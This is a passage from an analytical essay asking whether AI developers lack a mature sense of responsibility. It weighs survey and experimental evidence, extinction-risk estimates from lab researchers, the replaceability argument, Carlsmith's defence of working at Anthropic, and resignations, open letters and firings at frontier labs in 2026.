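Cech followed 326 students, 55% of them at MIT, until 18 months after graduation. According to *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education*, UNC Charlotte's summary of her 2014 article, students' interest in public welfare declined during their degrees and did not return among those who took engineering jobs. Cech attributes this to a "culture of disengagement", a set of beliefs in which public welfare is marginal to "real" engineering. In the tables accompanying Cech's *Culture of Disengagement in Engineering Education?*,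 students who thought their programme took ethical and social issues seriously later scored higher on all four of her measures of concern for public welfare.

The 2010 paper describes the link between programmes and concern as causal, which the data can't support. Students were not randomly assigned to programmes, and idealistic students may be more likely to notice the ethical content of a course. Cech's 2010 models, which also accounted for sex and college, explained only about 4 to 6% of the variation in how much students' overall scores changed. First-year students had also given very high ratings, which left more room to go down than up.

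The larger problem for the immaturity claim is that Cech did not follow any history or business students, whose idealism might have faded just as fast. In remarks reported by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, she accepted that young adults may simply become more cynical, but replied that it would be just as troubling if engineering education did nothing to counteract this. That is a fair criticism of the courses, but it isn't evidence that engineers end up less concerned than other graduates.

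If Cech is right about the cause, "underdeveloped" is also the wrong word for these students, because they began their training with more concern for the public than they had a few years later. Most of them have probably never built an AI system, so her results are better evidence of what technical training can do than of what AI developers are like.

### Would feeling more responsible change anything?

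If a weak sense of responsibility leads to harmful products, strengthening it should make developers more careful. *'It wasn't me'* (Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons, 2024) tested part of this with 263 programmers living in the United States. Each read one of two short texts about what leading AI experts supposedly agreed on. One said that a programmer's job was technical, and that preventing bias was up to other teams, companies and governments. The other said that the job was both technical and ethical, and that programmers shared the responsibility for preventing bias.

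The programmers then rated statements from 1 to 7. Those who had read that ethics was part of their job felt more responsible, averaging 5.57 against 4.80 for the others. They also expressed a stronger intention to correct bias, averaging 5.36 against 4.72. But the averages show that nearly all of the difference in intention came from programmers who were less keen on equality between social groups.

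| | Told that preventing bias was others' job | Told that they shared the responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Less in favour of group equality | 3.71 | 5.02 |
| More in favour of group equality | 5.61 | 5.70 |

The experiment deals directly with felt responsibility, which most of the other surveys barely touch. Because participants were randomly assigned a text, the text probably caused the difference in their answers. A five-minute survey can change what people think their job includes, but it can hardly change their "moral maturity", which Román Almánzar and colleagues say they wanted to gauge. The result therefore fits an institutional explanation quite well, since a company that tells its programmers to leave ethics to the lawyers gives them much the same message as the first text.

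No group read a neutral text, so the experiment cannot show whether one message raised people's sense of responsibility or the other lowered it. It also cannot show whether programmers differ from accountants, because all the participants were programmers. The scores also partly reflect politics, because the researchers defined their outcome as correcting bias against marginalised groups. Someone who opposes policies to equalise groups may score low out of political conviction. People disagree about whether that counts as immaturity, as they do with the Defining Issues Test.

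Stated intentions are also weak evidence of how people will act. Respondents rated their agreement with statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups." They could agree without giving anything up, but taking corrective action at work may mean missing a deadline, accepting a less accurate model or telling a manager that a supposedly finished product needs more work. Rest's fourth component, the persistence to carry out a decision, matters most in those situations, and a questionnaire can't test it. The programmers had also just read what experts supposedly thought, and some may have given the answer that seemed to be wanted.

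General statements of principle are even weaker evidence. Nearly all the professionals in McNamara and colleagues' experiment endorsed ethical behaviour, yet many chose to write the test-cheating software, and that choice was also hypothetical. The same doubt applies to discouraging answers, since an engineer who rates helping others as unimportant may still refuse to ship a dangerous product.

### Age, sex, pay and country

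Two groups can have different average values even if their work has not changed anyone's values. Suppose that in every occupation, women rate privacy at 80 out of 100 and men rate it at 75. A public that is half women will average 77.5, and a workforce that is one-fifth women will average 76. A critic could mistake this gap for an effect of AI work.

Sex, race and politics seem to account for part of the differences. In Jakesch and colleagues' survey, women and Black respondents rated most values as more important than other respondents did. Women made up 40% of the practitioners and 52% of the census-matched group, and Black respondents made up 2.2% and 15%. The researchers calculated that these demographic differences explained about 15% of the gap between the practitioners' lower ratings and the public's. Politics explained about 27% of the difference over fairness, because 52% of practitioners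 leaned liberal, compared with 26% of the public. In the UCL survey, 8% of women named bias as their greatest worry about AI, compared with 4% of men.

Age is a plausible cause, since young adults everywhere may think more about their own careers. The practitioners Jakesch and colleagues surveyed tended to be younger than the other respondents, but age made no clear difference to the ratings of any value. This weakens the comparison with teenagers, although the finding concerns opinions about AI rather than self-restraint.

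The effect of pay is harder to assess because these studies hardly measured it. Jakesch and colleagues matched their public sample to the census on household income but left income out when comparing the groups. Cech found no clear link between students' family income and their concern for public welfare, but a parent's income differs from a salary that depends on a product's success. Highly paid developers may play down risks because they profit from the technology. They may also have less experience of being refused a loan or dismissed from a job, decisions that AI systems now help to make. Other people on the same salary, such as lawyers, might overlook the same risks.

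The UCL team compared researchers from around the world with people in Britain. Country could explain any difference between the two groups, because people in different places live under different laws and hear different arguments. But the team found no substantial difference between the British researchers and the rest, which makes the comparison more trustworthy.

Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer (2025), in *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI*, found more variation when they asked 414 people in 43 countries about principles and rules for AI. North Americans said they were more familiar than Europeans with most of the principles. Europeans said they were more familiar with data protection, the right to privacy and the EU's AI Act, apparently because people had learned the rules that applied to them.

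Women, researchers and people in oversight roles, such as product managers, also generally reported more familiarity with the principles than others, while software testers and security staff reported less. Baldwin and colleagues measured what people said they knew. Such knowledge may help someone notice a moral problem, but Rest would not have counted it as sensitivity on its own. A security engineer who has never heard of "beneficence" may still work late to protect patients' records. The sample also included some people who used AI without developing it.

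A gap in values can still do harm even if sex or country explains it. If the field employs mostly men and men worry less about bias, its products may be more biased. But the remedy might then be to hire differently or consult more of the people affected, and teaching existing staff about responsibility might achieve little.

A fair test of the immaturity claim would compare frontier-lab engineers with engineers of similar age, sex, education, pay and country at, for example, banks and drug companies. It would need to test whether they noticed harms in realistic projects as well as ask what they valued. Even then, a gap could mean that AI attracts people with particular values or that working in AI changes people. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to do what Cech did and follow the same people over several years, starting before they took the job, while also following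 people who chose other work.

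## The argument from building what one believes to be dangerous

Some critics see no need to compare AI developers with anyone else, because they think the developers' own statements are damning enough. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some AI developers believe that the technology they are building could kill everyone.
2. They keep building it.
3. A person with a mature sense of responsibility who believed this would stop.
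4. Therefore these developers' sense of responsibility is deficient.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but only for developers who believe that what they are building is dangerous. The argument applies to an engineer who has studied the danger and worries about it, but not to one who has never thought about it, even though on most views the second engineer shows less social responsibility. Critics who use the argument need a different one to criticize the second engineer.

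The word "building" also covers very different jobs. Some people work on pretraining, the first stage of making a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. Their work makes models more capable. A colleague at the same company who checks the finished model for signs of deception may be making a catastrophe less likely.

### How many developers believe it

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what people intend), put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%. He gave the figure when he publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He added, according to Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to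 solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than any human.

Hubinger also wrote that the risk from present models was low (Financial Express, 2026). He was worried about superintelligence arising from AI systems that improve themselves. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, 2026) reports that other AI researchers share this concern, with 20 of the 25 interviewed naming the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. So Hubinger does not think that Anthropic's current product might kill everyone, though today's models are a step towards the ones he fears.

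Samuel Marks, who leads another research team at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Marks was speaking for himself and not for the company. Marks thinks companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

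The remark about seniority is one manager's impression. It could be true because senior staff know more about the dangers, or because unusually worried people joined Anthropic early and have since been promoted. If Marks is right, it is wrong to picture AI developers as heedless young people. But the second premise then becomes more troubling, because the most worried people also have the most power to stop.

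People from other labs have given similar estimates. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). The non-profit Palisade Research filmed interviews with current and former lab employees and has released 12. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds of extinction to a coin toss, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. But SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that safety-team members are over-represented.

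A much broader survey of AI researchers has run four times, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. For the latest round, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues. About 10% replied in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. The survey asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher, and 26% put it at 25% or higher.

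In 2023 the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median later doubled, but the mean hardly moved. If many people answer in round numbers, a median can jump from 5% to 10% after fairly few of them change their minds.

Hubinger's figure is similar to the survey's median, but his claim is much bolder. The survey's general question had no deadline and included outcomes in which people survive but are left powerless. Hubinger put the chance of everyone dying within ten years at more than 10%. A researcher with the median view could think Hubinger was far too pessimistic.

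The survey is also weak evidence about frontier-lab staff, at whom the argument is aimed. They are probably under-represented, because their companies now publish less at the venues from which the team drew its list. The answers also predate the hacking incidents of 2026. Still, the survey shows that the first premise holds for many researchers, if "could" means a one-in-ten chance and the loss of human power counts alongside extinction. It does not show that most developers expect to face the danger by 2030.

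The survey team also asked which global pace of AI development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Equal shares chose faster and slower (34% each), and 29% chose the current pace. Since 51% put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, quite a few researchers probably believe this without wanting development to slow down. They may all be irresponsible, or they may disagree with the critics about what the belief requires of them.

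Some people doubt that the frightening statements are sincere. *Silicon Valley voices growing concern over existential risks of AI* (Ghaffary, 2026) reports that listeners have often dismissed them as a way for technology leaders to advertise their products or attract favorable regulation. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because a lab pays her. If the fears were fake, the first premise would be false and the right charge would be dishonesty. But marketing poorly explains the answers to a survey that probably included few frontier-lab staff, and it explains Coxon's resignation even less well.

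### Coxon's resignation

Coxon is a 27-year-old British researcher who studied mathematics at Cambridge. At school he read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines smarter than people. In 2023 he joined OpenAI through a scheme for researchers new to AI and worked on pretraining. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* quotes a former colleague who called him a "normal researcher", with the typical concerns of people in the job. A friend tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. He worried about superintelligence but assumed governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

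Earlier in 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He again worked on pretraining there, until he arranged a transfer to safety research a week before he left. The Free Press Journal reports that the transfer did not relieve what he called a "feeling of impending doom". On 8 September he announced on X that he had resigned and was leaving the industry. He wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly" and accused them of "gambling with our lives". The posts had more than 100 million views within days, although Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had given much the same warning at least four times since 2023.

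Coxon also gave up money by leaving Anthropic after four months, because employees must stay for six before they can keep any of their shares. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. The company was reportedly preparing for a stock-market listing that could value it at nearly $2 trillion, so even a small holding might have been worth a lot. He still owns shares in OpenAI, and the slowdown he wants could reduce their value.

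The sacrifice is good evidence that Coxon believes what he says, but not that he is right about the danger. It also doesn't show that colleagues who kept their shares are less worried, because they may share his fear but disagree with him about what to do.

His accusation was also narrower than "gambling with our lives" suggests. He told Mills he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he expected a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners. He thought its safety efforts were sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. But he had come to believe that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at a wide range of tasks unless governments acted or the industry slowed down together. He rejects the label "whistleblower" because he sees himself as saying in public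 what AI researchers already say in private.

Some AI enthusiasts see the resignation as part of a coordinated plot to bring in regulation that favours the biggest companies. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked for advice from friends and people working on AI safety, who helped spread his statements. Even if they had planned the publicity together, that would have no bearing on whether his argument was sound.

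### Two diagnoses

Coxon expected readers to ask why people who believed this were still building AI, and he answered separately for each company. He wrote that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Staff at Anthropic, in his account, understood the stakes but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

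What he wrote about OpenAI supports the immaturity claim fairly directly. People can agree that a danger is real, and even quantify it, without letting it affect what they do at work. In Rest's terms, they have noticed the moral question, but it does not motivate them. Lessons about AI risk would help them little because they have already heard the arguments.

His account of Anthropic seems to describe an institutional problem, since competition would put pressure on almost anyone who worked there. But the staff are "locked in" only as long as they believe their rivals would do worse, and they could be mistaken about that. Coxon told Mills there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped people justify pushing ahead. He also called joining the race a "hubristic gamble". Hubris is a fault of character, but a different one from not caring. The staff he describes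 resemble Bebeau's dentists, who broke the rules because they felt so responsible for their patients.

These are one man's impressions of two large companies, and he had spent only four months at the second. His own career also casts doubt on the third premise. If a responsible person who believed AI could kill everyone would stop building it, Coxon may have been irresponsible for much of the time he worked on pretraining. But by his account, what changed was his expectation that governments would step in, so his conscience may have been much the same in 2024 as on the day he left.

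### The replaceability argument

The third premise is false if it means that people should always stop doing something that could kill. A surgeon may perform an operation with a one-in-ten chance of killing the patient if leaving the disease untreated is more dangerous. Whether to stop depends on what would happen otherwise, and developers who stay usually argue about that.

According to the replaceability argument, declining to do the work changes little because someone else would do it, perhaps worse. Geoffrey Hinton used this argument in 2023, when he told The New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse" that "If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." He was probably right that others would have developed neural networks, since many people were working on them. But by calling the argument an excuse and a consolation, he implied that it had not entirely settled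 the matter for him.

Philosophers have argued about such cases for decades. In 1973 Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, who is offered a job at a laboratory developing chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal. Someone who looks only at consequences would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this advice treats George's deepest commitments as one more item to weigh. He thought that what George himself does has a special importance for George, even if the weapons are developed either way.

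The argument also has a factual weakness. If a lab competes hard to hire a particular researcher, its managers evidently do not think the next candidate is as good. If that researcher declines, the work may still get done, but later or less well, and a delay of a few months could help the people trying to make the systems safe.

In his final appeal to researchers at the labs, Coxon asked whether they should put their heads down and tell themselves that "it's happening anyway", or use the moment to demand different conditions, according to the translation in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. A lab can replace a single researcher who leaves, but it would have much more trouble replacing several hundred who made the same demand together.

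### Careful people at the front

Hinton's excuse is at most a reason to think staying does little harm. Many safety-minded developers go further and argue that staying does good, because if somebody is going to build superintelligence, it had better be people who are afraid of it. Nanda told Palisade's interviewers that he would leave if he did not believe his work directly reduced the risks. Stanciuc describes the situation as "not hypocrisy but a trap", in which everyone seems to believe in the danger and nobody thinks they can stop alone.

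The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defended such a choice in a long 2025 essay. He had spent nearly seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, mostly studying AI risks, and was about to join Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He accepts much of the case against Anthropic. He thinks AI has a double-digit chance of "destroying the entire future of the human species", and that Anthropic itself might play an important part in that. He believes that nobody has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser and better-coordinated world would not yet let any company try.

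He also does not think that the benefits of advanced AI justify a company taking such a risk. In his view, the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence rely on the possibility that someone else will build it anyway.

Carlsmith thinks that Anthropic probably does more good than harm. In his view, frontier labs are well placed to set an example in testing for danger, share credible evidence of it and support regulation, and he feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic. But he is less sure of this than he would like to be, and his decision to work there does not depend on it. He argues that a person can do good within an organisation that does harm overall, so he mainly asks what difference his own presence would make.

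He also considers how the job might corrupt his judgement. Owning shares could make him reluctant to do anything that would hurt the company, so he intends to arrange his finances so that he can comfortably leave or see the shares fall. He has agreed with Anthropic that he needs its approval only for public writing about his own work there. He thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race on its own, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. He writes that if he concludes joining was a mistake, he hopes to admit it and leave.

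Carlsmith accepts the first two premises and rejects the third. He may be wrong, and the essay may even be one of the elaborate justifications that Rest warned about. But his reasons would be surprising from someone with an underdeveloped sense of responsibility. They do less to justify the work of a pretraining researcher, whose main contribution is to make the feared technology more powerful. Few developers have also examined their motives as publicly as he has.

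### How much good must one person do?

Ruth, the invented engineer, makes models more capable and thinks the chance of catastrophe is one in ten. Suppose the risk would be exactly 10% if her job stayed empty, and that her work raises it to 10.01% by bringing dangerous systems closer. To make up for this, she must find another way to lower the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or a thousandth of the total, perhaps by spotting a serious flaw or persuading her managers to delay a launch.

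But someone else would probably do the job if Ruth didn't. If a replacement would raise the risk by 0.009 points, Ruth's presence adds only 0.001 more, and she needs to do only a tenth as much good as before. The replacement might also do some good, though. If he would do half as much as Ruth, only half of her good depends on her being there, and the amount she needs to do doubles.

| If Ruth stayed away | Risk her presence adds | Reduction she must bring about to break even |
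|---|---|---|
| Nobody would do the job | 0.010 points | 0.010 points |
| A replacement would do 90% of the harm and none of the good | 0.001 points | 0.001 points |
| A replacement would do 90% of the harm and half of the good | 0.001 points | 0.002 points |

In general, Ruth's presence lowers the total risk only if

(good she does − good the replacement would do) > (harm she does − harm the replacement would do).

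To justify staying, then, Ruth has to be easy to replace as an engineer but hard to replace as a safeguard. Both can be true if careful people are scarcer than skilled ones. But she is less likely to be hard to replace as a safeguard at a lab that already attracts careful people, since her replacement would probably be careful too. At a reckless lab her caution would be rarer, but her managers might ignore it. Carlsmith recognises a version of this problem when he says that Anthropic may already employ too large a share of the people who work on AI safety.

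The figures in the table are small, but about eight billion people are at risk, so 0.001 percentage points corresponds to 80,000 deaths on average. Ruth cannot estimate her influence to a thousandth of a point when people in her industry put the total risk anywhere from almost nothing to 70%. She can't use the calculation to decide whether to stay, but she can use it to work out what evidence to look for. If after three years at the lab she can point to a launch she delayed, or a flaw she caught that others would have missed, she has some reason to think she does more good than harm. Her case is much weaker if she can only say that she would speak up in an emergency.

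### What critics reply

Every lab can reason this way. Suppose one company working alone would create a 10% risk. Four more enter the field, and each adds three percentage points by speeding up the race but expects to remove four by being more careful. If only one of them removes four points and the others remove none, the total risk rises to 18%, even though all four expected to lower it. The same can happen with individuals, since each new recruit also helps a lab go faster.

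Labs could escape the pressure they put on one another by slowing down together. In July 2026, more than 1,300 of their employees asked for help to do this. Carlsmith also supports it, and says it would in principle remove the justification for building superintelligence now. Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement. SMARTmania reports that he told Reuters they could stop on their own. A lab that did so would give up its influence over the others, but it would also stop adding to the pressure on them.

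Critics also point out that the belief is convenient. A developer who concludes that the world needs her at a frontier lab gets to keep her salary, her shares and some of the most interesting technical work available. Two of Bandura's mechanisms, moral justification and advantageous comparison, fit her reasoning very well. But convenient beliefs can still be true, and people who leave can also deceive themselves, because a clear conscience is pleasant whether or not anyone is safer. One way to test her sincerity is to ask under what conditions she would quit. If she has been at a lab for years and cannot think of any, she is probably rationalising. Nanda and Carlsmith have both given conditions.

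The last objection is that the people at risk have not agreed to the risk. They cannot opt out of superintelligence the way a surgeon's patient can refuse an operation. The computer scientist and author Cal Newport responded to Hubinger's estimate with an essay titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. "Threatened" is unfair to Hubinger, who was making a forecast and plainly did not want it to come true. But a forecast of disaster sounds different when the forecaster's employer is helping to bring it closer. Carlsmith agrees with the objection as it applies to companies, and writes that none should be in a position to impose this kind of risk on every living human.

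The argument applies less clearly to individual employees. A researcher who only makes dangerous systems safer does not need the public's permission, any more than a passer-by needs permission to put out a fire. Ruth does need some answer to the argument, because she makes the systems more powerful. She cannot justify the harm she does simply by pointing to a greater good, just as a doctor who saves lives at work may not drive home drunk. The best she can do is tell the public what she believes, as Hubinger and Marks did, and support rules that would take the decision away from her employer, even if she would lose her job as a result.

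The third premise is easier to defend if it allows for such cases. A responsible person who believed her work might help kill everyone would stop unless she had specific reasons to think her presence lowered the risk. She would also want someone other than her employer to decide whether the work went ahead. Carlsmith comes close to meeting this standard, but the people Coxon described at OpenAI do not, if he described them accurately.

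## What protests, resignations and refusals show

Resigning costs a developer a salary, and signing a letter may annoy an employer, so acts like these can be better evidence of what Rest called moral motivation and character than questionnaires are. The strength of that evidence depends on what people gave up or risked, how many took part and what they wanted.

### Project Maven and the right to warn

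In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter asking the company to abandon Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Some resigned, and Google decided not to renew the contract. These employees considered a customer's use of Google's technology partly their concern, whereas the Australian developers Orr and Davis interviewed often left such matters to clients and users. Most of the Google employees probably did not work on Maven, though, so they were not asking to give up their own projects.

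A much smaller group published a letter in 2024 asking AI companies for a "right to warn" the public. Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind, according to Robins-Early's *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*. The Hill reported that six of the 13 stayed anonymous. The signatories wrote that "broad confidentiality agreements block us from voicing our concerns", and they asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee, as Engadget's *Former OpenAI, Google and Anthropic workers are asking AI companies* reports. The number of signatures is a poor measure of how many developers were worried, because people bound by such agreements could not easily say so.

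### Reasons for leaving

In February 2026 two researchers resigned within days of each other. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI, which was exploring advertising in ChatGPT. Users had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and careers, and Scripps News reports that she feared advertising would give the company a reason to influence them in ways nobody understood and to make them more dependent. Her worry resembles that of Tom, the invented engineer who refused to make a chatbot plead with lonely users. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, wrote that "the world is in peril" and suggested that it was hard to make sure an organisation's principles guided what it did.

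Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in July because Google had signed a deal with the Pentagon that, in his view, lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*, he had first gathered more than 250 employees behind a petition and sent DeepMind's leaders a 25-page alternative. Google says it still opposes domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner replies that these commitments are not binding. Even someone who thinks he misjudged the contract could credit him with at least three of Rest's four components, because he noticed a danger, formed a view, proposed a remedy and gave up his job when it failed.

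The other petitioners are harder to assess. They opposed something management wanted, which takes more nerve than agreeing, but presumably most of them stayed when Google went ahead. Some may have thought that losing an argument over one contract was no reason to leave, and others may have needed the salary.

More people left after Coxon did. Punto Informatico's *Ha scritto i report sulla sicurezza di OpenAI, poi se n'è andato* lists Robert O'Callahan, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels of Google DeepMind, Joe Benton of Anthropic, and David Robinson, who wrote OpenAI's safety reports. Robinson told NPR that trying things out in public had worked well for chatbots (WBOI, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026). But he thought AI agents needed safeguards like an airport's, where one tired mechanic ticking the wrong box cannot cause a disaster.

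Punto Informatico reports that Silicon Valley reminds Robinson of a band of overconfident young men. This resembles Reich's comparison to a teenager, and it comes from someone who spent three and a half years at a frontier lab. But Robinson's proposed remedy is layers of checks, which a company would need even if everyone in it were humble.

On 5 October New York magazine published interviews with eight former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which the Chinese commentator 不懂经 (2026) summarises in *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？*. The eight had long known about the dangers, and some had joined because of them, but their trust in the companies' leaders had changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, recalled leaders who listened carefully, said they agreed and then did nothing. Jeff Wu, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that OpenAI emphasised the benefits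 of AI and played down the most extreme risks, while Anthropic relied on a story in which its competitors were evil. Pamela Mishkin, who had led economic research at OpenAI, was more concerned about the pain of job losses than about extinction.

If these accounts are accurate, the eight already felt responsible when they joined, and left because they lost confidence that they could act on that responsibility there, not because their consciences had matured. They had come to doubt that their workplace met MacIntyre's third condition for moral agency, which is that a workplace lets people act on their judgement.

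Sceptics point out that the people raising the alarm helped to build what they now criticise. Punto Informatico finds the objection understandable but replies that insiders know the weak points best. Robinson's delay in speaking out matters more for the immaturity claim. He had been responsible for the safety reports on twelve model releases before he condemned the culture in public, which resembles the sequence Oppenheimer described of building first and arguing afterwards. He may have objected in private much earlier.

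### A letter that executives signed too

On 28 July, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of several labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The statement had 1,134 signatories on the first day and later reached 1,386.

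*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces the first day's list of signatories, which has the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI near the top, along with Dario Amodei. OpenAI also issued a supportive statement, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. An engineer takes little risk by signing a letter that the boss has signed. Still, 267 of the first 1,134 signatories, nearly a quarter, withheld their names. They evidently thought that signing openly could harm them, though it is unclear whether they feared their managers or only strangers on the internet.

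Seventy signatories added comments, and they wanted different things. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that slowing AI without proper care could do more harm than good, so he wanted a plan ready in case somebody tried it. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, was afraid of every future he could foresee without a negotiated slowdown soon. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead.

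Many of the comments describe a race between companies or countries without mentioning the writer's own part in it. Swante Scholz of Google came closer to acknowledging his when he wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics". The letter is therefore much better evidence that the writers are worried than that they feel responsible.

A few signatories later resigned. Coxon, O'Callahan, Chughtai and Engels, who were all on the first day's list, left within about ten weeks.

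### What share of the staff signed

Jasmine Wang, a signatory who then worked at OpenAI, guessed that the 1,386 people made up about 8 to 10% of all frontier-lab employees. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, quotes her post. Her guess implies that the labs employ between 14,000 and 17,000 people:

1,386 ÷ 0.10 ≈ 13,900

1,386 ÷ 0.08 ≈ 17,300

The share who signed depends mainly on whom one counts. Google employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom have nothing to do with training frontier models. Including them all would bring the share below 1.4%. Counting only the people who build and test models might raise it above 10%, but one would then also have to exclude some signatories, such as a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

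On the first day, 533 signatories worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Anthropic's 533 would be 11% of its staff if it had 5,000 employees and 5% if it had 10,000. Anthropic is far smaller than Google, so a much larger proportion of its staff must have signed. Anthropic's staff may feel more strongly about the danger, but signing was probably also safest there because the chief executive and several co-founders had signed too.

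### What silence can mean

Even an exact figure for the signatories would not give the share of developers who feel responsible. In a hypothetical lab with 1,000 employees, 300 feel strongly responsible for the effects of their work. Nine of the 300 resign publicly in protest, and one of the other 700 resigns publicly to get attention. Nine of the ten public resignations are sincere, so each is good evidence about the person who left. But 291 of the 990 who remain, or 29%, still feel strongly responsible, which is hardly less than the original 30%.

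A letter covers more people but reveals less about each of them. Suppose that 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees feel strongly responsible, and that 90 of them sign a letter, along with 35 of the other 700. Then 72% of the 125 signatories feel strongly responsible, compared with 24% of the 875 people who didn't sign. That 24% is 210 people, more than twice the 90 who signed. These numbers are invented, but at a real lab, too, most of the people who feel strongly responsible could easily be among those who don't sign.

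Developers might have declined to sign "Pacing the Frontier" for many reasons besides indifference. Hitzig's concern was advertising, which the statement did not mention. Others may have distrusted the government, thought the request too weak, or believed a slowdown would help China.

Some employees were already objecting in private. The Straits Times' *Inside the snowballing conversations at AI companies about a doomsday*, an article from The New York Times, quotes an Anthropic employee's internal message about Coxon's posts, "It's what we've all been saying." The reporters drew on a dozen employees at several companies. Six sources said staff were urging top executives to pause development, and two said workers joked about having lost count of the open letters they had signed. Connor Leahy, who campaigns for AI regulation, told the reporters that people had long kept quiet for fear of seeming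 too alarmist.

Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* reports that more than two dozen sources told Axios in November that researchers and executives were divided over whether to continue developing the most advanced models. Reporters look for people with something to say, so neither article can show how common such views are. But given both articles, we can't safely assume that employees who haven't spoken publicly have kept their views to themselves.

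Silence can also reinforce itself, because people who think they are alone are less likely to speak. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter asking their leaders to stand together against Pentagon demands that Anthropic had refused. They wrote that the Pentagon's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand". More than 160 people at Google had signed when Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) reported on the letter. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, gave a similar reason for signing the July statement. He hoped it would help everyone see that others thought coordination might be necessary.

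Contracts have kept some people quiet too. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, the company made him choose between signing a promise not to disparage it and risking the shares he had already earned. He refused to sign and eventually kept the shares, but he could not have counted on that at the time.

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it denied ever dismissing anyone for raising concerns. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the company suspected the three of passing details of its model designs to an outside researcher and had asked them to unlock their personal phones. They deny breaking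 any rules, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

Outsiders do not have enough evidence to decide between these accounts. Colleagues may not either, which matters if they are considering speaking to an outside safety group. The three asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with such groups, so that nobody has to guess. Before his dismissal, Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Since October, an OpenAI employee's silence has been weaker evidence of indifference.

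### Distress

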